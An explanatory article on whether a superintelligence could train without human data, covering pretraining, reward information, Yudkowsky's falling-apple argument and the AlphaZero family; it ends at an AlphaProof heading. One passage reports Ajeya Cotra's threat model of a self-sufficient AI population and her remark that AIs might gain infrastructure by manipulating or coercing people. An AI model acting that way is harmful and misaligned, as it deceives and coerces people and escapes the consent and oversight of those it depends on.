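# Whether a superintelligence could find training data without humans

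## What training without human data would mean

Training data is the material an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns from. Today's leading systems learn mostly from human data, meaning material that people wrote, recorded, demonstrated, labelled or rated. A superintelligence would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. None is known to exist, and researchers disagree about whether one would still need human data or could learn instead from sensors, simulators, experiments and its own trials.

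People disagree partly because the phrase "without human data" can mean different things. A system could learn without human writing and still depend on people for the problems it practises on, the score it is trained to raise and the electricity it uses.

### How developers train a model

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning raw data, which can take a lot of labour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few developers to show this work in detail, as it did for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team reduced 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to 9.7 billion by removing spam, duplicates and text in languages other than English.

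Pretraining comes next. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training program then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. For example, the model learns to assign most of the probability to "Paris" after "The capital of France is". Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is always the next token. Olmo 3's pretraining mix held 5.9 trillion tokens: 76% from web pages, 14% from academic documents, about 7% from program code, and nearly all the rest from mathematical web pages and papers.

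The result is a base model, which continues text well but has had little practice at following requests. Developers teach this skill with demonstrations, in a step called supervised fine-tuning. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark paper built on the Olmo family, defines the step as more next-token training on pairs of prompts and responses. For example, the prompt might be a long letter with a request for a one-sentence summary, and the response a good summary. A person or another model may have written the response. Ettinger and colleagues included synthetic data in this step, meaning data that a model or program produces.

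In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the answers that earned a higher reward more likely. The reward can come from people. For example, raters might compare two replies to a question about back pain and choose the clearer one. A reward model then learns to predict such choices and scores new replies in the raters' place. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of chosen and rejected replies. The reward can also come from a verifier, a procedure such as a proof checker or a test suite that determines whether an answer is right with no person involved. For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 gets a reward only if its final answer is 408.

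All this requires computer hardware. Training the first large Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, including 47 days for the base model. Ettinger and colleagues estimate the cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip per hour.

### The five human contributions

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, describe learning in current AI as something that developers have outsourced to human experts. Two formulas in their paper help to locate those experts. One covers learning from observation, which includes pretraining:

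θ* = arg min E[ L( f(x_in), x_tar ) ], for data x drawn from a collection D

Training adjusts the model's internal settings θ so that, on average over the collection, the output f gives for the input part of each item is as close as possible to the target part. L measures the error. A separate rule splits each item into input and target, for example by hiding the next word. People gather the collection and design the rule.

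The other formula covers learning from action:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

An agent's policy π is its way of choosing an action a in each state s of its environment. The environment is whatever the agent acts on and gets observations from, such as a game, a program, a simulator or the physical world. Training looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards r, where later rewards are discounted by a factor γ below 1. People usually build the environment and define r. They also make the chips that do the arithmetic and the sensors that report s, which are not part of this notation.

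So people contribute five kinds of thing, and "without humans" is a different claim for each.

| Human contribution | What people supply today | What doing without it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Web pages, papers, code, images, recordings, demonstrations | Learning from sensor data (measurements of the world before any person describes them) or from experience (data an agent produces by acting and recording what follows) |
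| Labels or ratings | Captions, a rater's choice between two replies, a user's thumbs-up | Predicting hidden parts of the data, or taking verdicts from a verifier |
| Tasks and environments | Mathematics problems, coding exercises, games, simulators | A system that sets its own problems, or works directly on the physical world |
| Goal or reward | The rule that a correct answer or a won game earns a point | A goal that no person chose, either directly or through a rule that a person wrote |
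| Machines and sensors | Chips, power, cameras, robots, laboratories | Machines that build, power and repair their own successors |

A system can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, used no human games, but people supplied the board, the definition of a win and the chips. A less obvious case is the language model variant Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which Ettinger and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with no separate stage of demonstrations or preference data. The "zero" refers only to the absence of those stages. The base model had already learned from trillions of tokens of mostly human text, and its developers had deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the later part of that training data.

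Commercial models use data from every row of the table. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion text tokens, along with conversations from ChatGPT users and examples of office work that the company paid for or commissioned from experienced professionals. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, mentions preference data for reinforcement learning and feedback from users.

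Two kinds of data in the table, synthetic data and video, are hard to classify. OpenAI made some of GPT-5.5's synthetic data with an earlier model, GPT-5.4. No person wrote those examples, but GPT-5.4 had learned from people, so the examples count indirectly as human content. A video camera measures light whether or not anyone describes the scene, but a person usually decided where to point it. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.5's audio and video reached the model partly as transcripts, captions and metadata. Footage used in that form is closer to text than to sensor data.

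### Three questions to keep apart

Training without human data could mean that a system starts from nothing human, that one which has already learned from human data continues without more, or that it does so without people's cooperation. Discussions often conflate these possibilities, though evidence about one may have little bearing on another.

Starting with nothing from humans would exclude nearly everything developers do now, including RL-Zero and training on synthetic data from any existing language model. A strict reading would also exclude human-built environments and human-chosen goals, so hardly any experiment would qualify. Researchers can test a narrower version, in which the system starts with no human content or ratings but people provide the environment.

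A weaker claim is that training could continue without more human data, and some evidence supports a partial form of it. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) tested agents on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. Its method starts from expert demonstrations. In the situations an expert reached, the agent tries several other actions and learns from what follows. This method beat plain imitation of the full set of demonstrations while using one eighth of them on WebShop and half on ALFWorld. The agent's experience therefore replaced part of the human data, but extra demonstrations still raised the scores, and the agent's own trials started from situations the experts had reached.

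Needing human data is separate from needing human cooperation, because data that already exists needs no further consent. Harris (2025), in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, notes that developers scraped most of their material from the internet without its creators' knowledge or agreement. A system could keep learning from copied archives long after people had stopped writing for it. Even a system that had never processed a human sentence would stop if its operators cut the power. The last row of the table matters most for this question.

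Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, described the extreme case in January 2026. She defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with their physical infrastructure, that could copy itself indefinitely if every human died. Such a population would have to run robots that maintain power plants, mine quartz, make silicon wafers and etch them into chips. Cotra wrote that AI systems clearly lacked the necessary abilities, but she thought it more likely than not that such a population would exist within ten years. The definition requires AI systems to be deployed in these jobs already, so systems that could run a power grid would not qualify if people still ran it.

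Much weaker conditions might matter sooner. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation in Asterisk magazine, Cotra suggested asking how many people a population of AIs would need, and whether those people would need expertise or could just follow the AI's directions. She has also pointed out that AIs might get some of their infrastructure by manipulating or coercing people. The AIs would then still depend on human labour, but no longer on anyone's informed agreement.

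### Silver and Sutton's thesis

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a book chapter by David Silver and Richard Sutton released as a preprint in April 2025, divides the recent history of AI into three eras. Silver led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, where he was central to AlphaZero. Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, has won the Turing Award.

In the era of simulation, programs learned by trial and error in games and other closed problems with exact rewards. They beat the best humans at several of these, but the method did not extend to open-ended real-world problems. In the era of human data, language models gained breadth from text written by people but, on Silver and Sutton's account, lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. The era of experience, which they consider imminent, would combine the language models' breadth with the earlier programs'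 ability to discover knowledge.

Silver and Sutton argue that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system. That data also lacks the theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet. A fixed method of generating synthetic data helps only until the system outgrows it. They say a system needs a source of data that improves as it does, and that it can get this by interacting with an environment, because a more capable agent gets into harder situations and can record what happens there. They add that an agent trained on the human reasoning of 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago might have used Newton's. People moved past each framework by making hypotheses and running experiments, and Silver and Sutton expect that machines will have to do the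 same.

They imagine this experience arriving in streams. A language model typically handles a short exchange and carries little or nothing into the next one. An agent with a stream would act, observe and adapt over months or years. For example, a health assistant might follow a user's sleep, activity and diet through a wearable device and change its advice as the results came in. The agent's rewards would come more from measured consequences than from a rater's opinion.

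"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for formal mathematics, as its main example of the shift away from human data. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. Mathematics suits this method because the checker can determine exactly whether each attempt is correct, while no comparable check exists for a health assistant's advice.

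Silver and Sutton predict that experience will "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems". This is a claim about relative amounts, since a system could learn from a thousand times more experience than text and still have needed the text to begin. They do not claim that a system could begin without it. In a footnote they say that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience. They also expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of autonomous learning. *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), a page from the Edmonton institute Amii on a lecture Sutton gave about the paper, has the same qualification, describing a shift away from learning "solely" from human data.

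In talks, both men have shown a video of an infant exploring its toys, according to Harris and NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). The infant is a very good example of learning by trial but a weaker one of learning without people because, as Dupoux and colleagues observe, a toddler with a new toy may also copy another child or follow a caretaker's instructions.

Outsiders cannot easily measure how far the shift has gone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that recent gains have come increasingly from the stages after pretraining and from extra computation while a model is in use. This fits the thesis, although those stages also use human demonstrations and ratings. The summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic give broad size ranges for text and images but no figure for experience.

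The opposing view is that human data will remain the foundation, because learning by trial takes a great many attempts and each attempt on a real physical system takes time and money, as the particle physicist Kyle Cranmer objected on a panel with Silver. Human records contain the results of trials people have already run, and a system that didn't use those records would have to spend time and money repeating the trials.

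## What theory says can be learned from sensor readings

Cranmer's objection that trials are slow and costly is weaker if a learner needs few of them. If a superintelligence could work out the laws of physics from a few seconds of video, it would have little reason to consult human records of past experiments. The best-known argument that it could do this comes from a short story.

### Three frames of a falling apple

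In *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the risks of AI, imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to flicker. Each second, one star becomes either brighter or dimmer, so each change carries one bit. After about a month and a half, people there have received 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits.

They notice that each group of 32 bits resembles the one before it and that the message roughly repeats after 16,384 bits, which suggests a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 bits in each cell. After years of work, two theories remain. The grid either shows objects in five-dimensional space projected onto a flat surface, or encodes a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by fixed rules. A second grid arrives ten years later. Its first 128 bits fit small movements of the five-dimensional objects and match none of the leading automaton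 theories. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate, and by the fifth the pictures look almost exactly as the new physics predicted.

Yudkowsky argues that real scientists use their data far less efficiently than this. A Bayesian reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it according to how well the hypothesis predicted the data. Yudkowsky says that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher. He adds that one frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

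Three frames matter because three positions are the fewest that reveal an acceleration:

a ≈ (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / Δt²

If three video frames taken a tenth of a second apart show that an apple has fallen 0, 5 and 20 centimetres, its acceleration is (20 − 2 × 5 + 0) / 0.1² = 1,000 centimetres per second squared, which is close to the acceleration due to gravity at the Earth's surface. A learner that knew neither the apple's size nor the camera's frame rate could calculate the acceleration only in pixels per frame squared.

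Yudkowsky accepts that one more bit of data can, on average, remove at most half of the remaining probability. Suppose the hypotheses that predict a 1 hold a share p of the probability. A 1 then arrives with probability p and removes the other 1 − p, while a 0 arrives with probability 1 − p and removes p. The average amount removed is 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of one half when p is one half.

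This limit is high. Twenty bits that each halve the possibilities could pick out one hypothesis from about a million, and a single grid holds more than four million bits. But Yudkowsky mentions two other conditions that matter more. A redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

### Solomonoff induction

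Yudkowsky measures his imaginary scientists against Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It works as follows:

1. List every program that could produce a stream of bits. Each program is a hypothesis about where the readings come from.
2. Give a program that is L bits long a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so that each extra bit of length halves the weight.
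3. Delete every program whose output disagrees with the readings so far.
4. Predict the next bit by comparing the total weight of the surviving programs that output 1 with the total weight of those that output 0. Then return to step 3.

Suppose the readings so far are 010101. A 10-bit program might print 01 forever, and a 20-bit program might print 01 three times and then only 1s. Both fit the readings, but the shorter program has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight. If no other programs fit, the method would put the probability that the next reading is 0 at about 99.9%.

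If a 10,000-bit program generates everything the sensor records, with no randomness, the method will favour the wrong bit at most 10,000 times, however long the readings continue. The true program starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and with a suitable way of writing programs, all the starting weights add up to at most 1. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, but the true program always keeps its weight, so there can be at most 10,000 mistakes. If the sensor recorded as many bits as one of Yudkowsky's grids, the method would get at most 0.24% of them wrong.

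Solomonoff also proved a version for environments that involve chance. Let μ be the true probability that the next bit is a 1, M the probability that the method gives it, and K the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. Then

Σ E[(M − μ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K

For a 10,000-bit environment, the expected squared error summed over all future readings is at most about 3,466. This limit covers infinitely many predictions, so the average error must shrink towards zero.

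However, the guarantee covers only predictions of readings that actually arrive. If two theories predict the same readings, the method can keep using the wrong one forever without making a mistake. The guarantee also sets no date by which mistakes will end, because a camera may run for years before it records something that distinguishes two theories. And the 10,000 bits would have to describe everything that affects the sensor, including the objects in view and the camera itself.

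No computer can carry out the method exactly. Some programs run for a very long time without printing anything, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. A computer can approximate the weights by running more programs for longer, but it cannot know how accurate the approximation is. Setting a time limit for each program makes the task possible in principle, but there are about 10³⁰¹⁰ programs of 10,000 bits, and only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A real system would need a way to find good hypotheses without trying them all. Human data is one way to do this, since textbooks already list hypotheses that worked.

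### titotal's objections

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied to Yudkowsky in 2023 with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* titotal grants that a superintelligence could learn a lot from the first few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its centre move farther across the picture than points near its edge, and patterns disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other. A superintelligence could infer from these changes that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object, and a third frame could suggest that objects accelerate.

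After that, titotal argues, each new frame adds less. Once a reasoner knows that the apple falls with constant acceleration, it can predict almost everything in the 21st frame from the first 20. More pixels may not help either, since a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on reveals no more than a cheap one.

Many theories also fit the frames equally well. The apple would fall the same way if the camera were on an accelerating spaceship, if the ground pulled on every object with a constant force, or if objects sped up by nature. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 10^25 times heavier than anything in the picture. Two apples falling side by side look like evidence against Newton, since they don't visibly move towards each other.

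The spaceship theory supports Yudkowsky's argument a little. Einstein built general relativity on the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects within a small region. A reasoner that considered the spaceship theory would therefore have one of Einstein's starting points, but no evidence for the rest of general relativity.

titotal's most concrete objection is that the relevant forces are too small for a webcam to detect. The post uses two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart, and contains an arithmetical error. Newton's law gives the force between them as

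F = G·m₁·m₂ / r² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons

The post rounds this to 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons and then gives the same number as the acceleration. Acceleration is force divided by mass, which here is 0.1 kilograms, so the number should be about ten times larger. The post also uses an outdated figure for the orbit of Mercury. Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity accounts for the difference. The post gives this difference as 38 arcseconds, which matches Urbain Le Verrier's 1859 estimate, but the standard value is now 43.

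| Quantity | titotal's figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of each apple | 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s² |
| Distance each apple moves in 10 seconds | 0.1 nanometres | 1.3 nanometres |
| Time until the apples collide, with no other forces | 5 days | About 30 hours |
| Mercury's unexplained shift per century | 38 arcseconds | 43 arcseconds |

The objection still holds after these corrections. If one pixel covers a millimetre, a movement of 1.3 nanometres is about 750,000 times smaller than the pixel. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the corrected force between the two apples. Averaging over a huge number of videos might not help, because one apple changes the airflow around the other, and the resulting push could look like attraction. The 43 arcseconds for Mercury is still only about a hundredth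 of a degree, and a video of an apple contains no information about Mercury.

### The best replies to titotal

Several readers defended Yudkowsky in the comments on titotal's post. One pointed out that Newton's theory and general relativity predict nearly the same force between everyday objects, so observing that force would not favour either theory. The choice would then depend on which is simpler, and a mind that knew the mathematics of curved space well might find general relativity about as simple as Newton's theory. titotal answered that Einstein's theory looks simple to someone who already knows about electromagnetism and the constant speed of light, but a reasoner with three frames knows about neither. For an apple in a room, a rule of constant downward acceleration is simpler than both theories.

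The commenter replied that titotal was confusing how easy a theory is to compute with how short it is to state. This is a fair point about Solomonoff induction, which ranks programs by length and ignores their running time, but it matters less for a machine that has to make predictions in a reasonable time.

Another reply was about the amount of data. A single picture can contain millions of bits, and commenters guessed that the basic laws of physics would fit into a very short program. One cited an estimate by Yudkowsky of about 500 bits. But a hypothesis has to predict pixels, so it must also describe the camera, the planet and the apple. Another commenter argued that these descriptions would be far longer than the laws. The method might then prefer more complicated laws if they made the scene easier to describe. Nobody in the discussion calculated either length, so the disagreement remains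 open.

Commenters also suggested studying light instead of the apple's fall. Shadows, highlights and perhaps water droplets that bend light on the apple might lead a reasoner to electromagnetism and from there to relativity. This seems more promising than measuring gravity, but titotal replied that a webcam reduces the light at each point to three numbers, for red, green and blue, which are too few to reconstruct a spectrum.

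One commenter asked whether titotal meant an ideal reasoner or one that could physically exist. The difference matters a lot, because an ideal reasoner that lists every short theory would have general relativity on its list before it saw any frames. Yudkowsky's claim may then be true, but it would reveal little about what a reasoner can learn from a camera. titotal makes the related point that a monkey at a typewriter could produce Newton's equation without deducing anything.

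The claim fails on the stronger reading, that the frames give the reasoner good grounds to believe in general relativity. titotal's pictures of an apple and some grass illustrate this, because both were computer graphics made with software that included neither theory of gravity.

### What acting adds to watching

titotal's conclusion is that an AI could find the laws of physics much faster than people did if it had the same information, but that it would still need the experiments. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s. He needed a heavy ball of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind. He arranged the world so that one small force would stand out, and a camera that happened to be running would have been very unlikely to record anything similar.

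Experiments can also answer questions that no amount of passive observation could settle. Suppose a camera watches a machine with a lever, which is up or down, and a lamp, which is on or off. There are two possible explanations of what it records:

- **The lever controls the lamp.** The lever is up half the time. The lamp matches it 90% of the time, meaning that it is on when the lever is up and off when the lever is down.
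- **The lamp controls the lever.** The lamp is on half the time. A motor moves the lever to match it 90% of the time.

Both explanations predict the same observations: up and on in 45% of the frames, down and off in 45%, and each mismatch in 5%. So even a million frames would not change the relative probability of the explanations. Solomonoff induction would not help either, because it would keep favouring the explanation with the shorter program.

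Now suppose the learner itself pushes the lever up. If the lever controls the lamp, the lamp will be on 90% of the time. If the lamp controls the lever, pushing the lever has no effect on the lamp, which will be on 50% of the time. If the learner pushes ten times and finds the lamp on nine times, the odds that the lever controls the lamp, rather than the reverse, rise by a factor of (0.9/0.5)⁹ × (0.1/0.5), or about 40.

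Passive observation is sometimes more informative than this. If the lever always moved shortly before the lamp changed, that would be some evidence that the lever was the cause, although a hidden third part could be controlling both. With three or more variables, the pattern of correlations can also rule out some causal explanations. A learner can also benefit from somebody else's experiment. A video of a person pushing the lever contains much of the same information as pushing it would, as long as the learner can tell that the person's choice did not depend on the lamp.

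This supports part of Silver and Sutton's case for experience, since an agent that acts can get evidence that even a very large archive of recordings lacks. It doesn't follow that the agent could do without human records, which would still save it many trials.

### How much a reward can teach

An agent that acts receives sensor readings, which it can try to predict. In reinforcement learning it also receives a reward, which usually contains far less information than the readings.

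The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares the two signals with a pair of formulas. If a learner gives the right answer a probability p and somebody then reveals the answer, it gains −log₂ p bits. If it only finds out whether its own attempt passed or failed, it gains on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Learning whether an attempt succeeded or failed provides at most one bit of information on average. At a success rate of 1%, it provides about 0.08 bits, because the learner expects to fail and usually does.

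| Chance of success | Information from seeing the answer | Average information from pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 0.0002 bits |
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 99% | 0.01 bits | 0.08 bits |

The first row corresponds to an untrained language model guessing the next token from a vocabulary of 100,000. The model learns almost nothing from the reward, even though it has the most to learn at this stage.

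A reward can also take a long time to arrive. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Toby Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that a model in pretraining can gain up to 16 bits per token at first and about 3 bits per token for most of the process. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets a single pass or fail. Ord guesses that the longest tasks take around a million tokens, which would make the information per token roughly a million times lower than in pretraining.

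Ord points out that these are upper limits and that a model may learn less. Developers can also give partial credit, which carries more than one bit. Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether a model succeeded at its task is nearly always useful to know, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment usually isn't.

Experiments support the idea that rewards carry little information. In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines trained models on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards contained at most 320,000 bits, so the team predicted that a very small change to the model would be enough to store what it learned. They froze the original model and trained an add-on with about 3 million adjustable numbers, which worked as well as retraining all 8 billion in the original model.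 By the same method, they calculated that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, received about 5.3 million bits of reward during training, only about a quarter more than one of Yudkowsky's grids contains.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reduced the change much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their model had about 7.6 billion parameters and initially scored 76% on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems for schoolchildren. Reinforcement learning that adjusted only 13 numbers (26 bytes in total) raised the score to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers on written solutions raised it to only 83%. The researchers think this is because a reward separates useful features of an answer from irrelevant ones, whereas a model that copies a written solution has to learn the wording as well as the reasoning.

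Part of this gain may come from how the model was tested. In other experiments in the same paper, the untrained model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K, and adjusting 13 numbers brought it to 91.8%. The improvement on harder problems was more convincing, with the average over six tests rising from 40.3% to 50.1%. Morris and colleagues mention that this family of models may have been pretrained on similar problems. Either way, 26 bytes cannot contain much mathematics, so nearly all of the ability must have been in the model already.

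*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (Beren, 2026), a self-described speculative essay, draws the same conclusion. It argues that rewards work well on language models because the few bits they provide concern exactly what the developers want, and because the model needs only a small adjustment. Rewards would not work for learning a language from scratch, which takes far more bits than they provide. Programs have learned games from scratch using rewards, but they needed enormous amounts of play.

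So a system that started without human data would probably have to learn most of what it knew by predicting its sensor readings. The formulas don't require the predicted data to be text. Suppose a camera delivers as many bits during one attempt at a task as one of Yudkowsky's grids contains, and 99% of them are redundant. The remaining 42,000 bits are still tens of thousands of times more than a pass or fail result can provide. Patel similarly argues that an entrepreneur whose company fails learns much more from what she saw along the way than from the failure itself.

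Most of the bits in sensor readings may be useless. A camera pointed at a tree records the movement of every leaf, and a learner that tries to predict all of it will use much of its capacity on details that do not matter for any task. Human writing has already been filtered, because people mostly write down what they find worth mentioning.

### Measurements inside human records

Human writing also contains many sensor readings, because people have recorded measurements for thousands of years. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Tycho Brahe, a Danish astronomer who spent decades recording the positions of the planets but never found the laws that describe their motion. Johannes Kepler later used Brahe's data to show that planets move in ellipses, which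 helped Newton develop his theory of gravity.

The page describes a hypothetical AI, trained only on texts written up to 1601, that must predict each position of Mars in Brahe's journal. Mars usually drifts in one direction against the stars, but every couple of years it moves backwards for a while. To predict the dates and positions well, the AI would have to capture regularities in the planet's motion that Brahe did not understand. Training would reward it for doing so even though its only goal was to predict what a person wrote next.

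This is a good answer to the claim that a model trained on human text can never know more than the people who wrote it. The text limits the model only where the writers' own ideas determined what they wrote, and Brahe's numbers depended on where Mars was. Many other human records also depend on what was observed, including weather logs, medical charts and laboratory notebooks. Notebooks are especially valuable because they record the experimenters' interventions as well as their observations.

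The example shows what training could reward in principle, but it is less clear what a real model would learn. The difficulty about rival theories applies here too. Ancient astronomers predicted planetary positions fairly well with circles moving on circles, and an AI might do the same with a complicated formula unrelated to gravity. According to a note on the page, language models trained on orbital paths have failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

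The precision of the records also matters. Brahe's best positions were accurate to about one or two arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). This was enough for Kepler to reject an early model of Mars's orbit that was wrong by up to 8 arcminutes. But the shift in Mercury's orbit that general relativity later explained came to only about 11 arcseconds, less than a fifth of an arcminute, over the 25 years or so that Brahe was observing. A superintelligence might have found Kepler's laws in Brahe's journals, but it would have needed better instruments to find evidence for general relativity.

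## Experiments in games, mathematics and code

In 2017 DeepMind built programs that began with random moves and within days beat champion programs at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). This was possible because a program that plays against itself can learn much more from each game than whether it won or lost, which is at most one bit of information.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of the board. DeepMind's first Go programs began by learning to predict the moves of human experts. One of them, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from games against itself.

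AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search. The network receives a board position and produces two outputs. One, p, gives a probability for every possible move. The other, v, is a number between −1 and +1 that predicts whether the player to move will lose or win. The network's settings are random at first, so both outputs are useless. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The program searches ahead from the current position by simulating 1,600 lines of play. At each point in a line, it follows the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the move has led to so far. U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore returns to moves that have worked well, but also tries likely moves that it has neglected.
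2. The program plays a move, favouring those that the search tried most often. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
3. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to the search's preferences and v moves closer to the actual result.
4. The improved network guides the search in a new set of games.

The third step reduces the quantity

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

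where z is the result of the game, π is the set of probabilities from the search, and the last term keeps the network's settings θ small. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, but the search tries them 200, 1,200 and 200 times because the second move keeps leading to good positions. Training then pushes the network's probabilities towards 12.5%, 75% and 12.5%.

The search usually finds stronger moves than the network would choose alone, so the network can improve by learning to imitate the search. Each position also provides a target for every possible move, which is much more information than the result of the game. The program can calculate this extra information because it has the exact rules, so it can work out what would follow from a move without playing it.

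The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for about three days and played 4.9 million games. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and later beat it by 100 games to 0. A larger version trained for about 40 days, played 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master used the same basic method but trained on human games and used features that people had designed. It had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

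Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves from a database of human games. This network played better at first, and it remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it as a player within 24 hours. The comparison slightly understates the value of human data, because the second network only imitated people and never practised. But AlphaGo Master, which had both human data and practice, also lost to AlphaGo Zero, so in Go human examples made the start faster but gave no lasting advantage.

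AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals play, then came to prefer variations that nobody had known. Human beginners learn early about ladders, which are capture sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training.

Much of the program's strength came from searching during play. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the network without search had a rating of 3,055. A lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 75% of games. The search used an exact simulation of the game, so the simulation was useful after training as well as during it.

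### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero extended the method to other games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained a separate network for each of three games but kept nearly all the settings the same. The strongest chess and shogi programs had relied on methods tailored to each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one design could master all three.

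| Game | Games of self-play | Training time | Opponent in 100 games | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | 60 | 0 | 40 |

The training times are short partly because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and another 64 to train the networks. A person playing one game of chess an hour without sleeping would need about 5,000 years to play 44 million games.

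Some chess experts objected that the match conditions, including a fixed minute per move, put Stockfish at a disadvantage. DeepMind responded with a 1,000-game match under conditions closer to a normal tournament, which it reported in *Science* in 2018. AlphaZero still won, with 155 wins and 6 losses.

The 2017 paper lists the knowledge that people gave AlphaZero. The network's inputs had the same grid structure as the board, and its outputs matched how pieces can move. Its designers gave the program the exact rules, which it used to simulate games and score final positions. They also set the amount of random exploration based on the typical number of legal moves, and used the typical length of chess and shogi games to set a limit after which a game was declared a draw.

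MuZero, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2020, searches for moves without using the game's rules. It instead learns a world model, which predicts how an environment will change. MuZero converts the current position into a list of numbers, then predicts how those numbers would change after each move it considers. It uses the new numbers to predict the reward, the likely winner and the best next move. Training compares these predictions with what happened in actual play.

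MuZero's world model only has to capture what matters for choosing moves and predicting rewards, not reproduce the whole board or screen. This is one way to keep a learner from wasting capacity on irrelevant details, such as the movement of leaves. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It also set new records on a collection of 57 Atari video games without a simulator to search with.

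MuZero still relied on ordinary software to run the games, supply the legal moves in the current position and determine who had won. It had to learn the rules only for positions that it simulated. People had also chosen the games, and the reward was still a win or a score.

### AlphaProof and the proof checker

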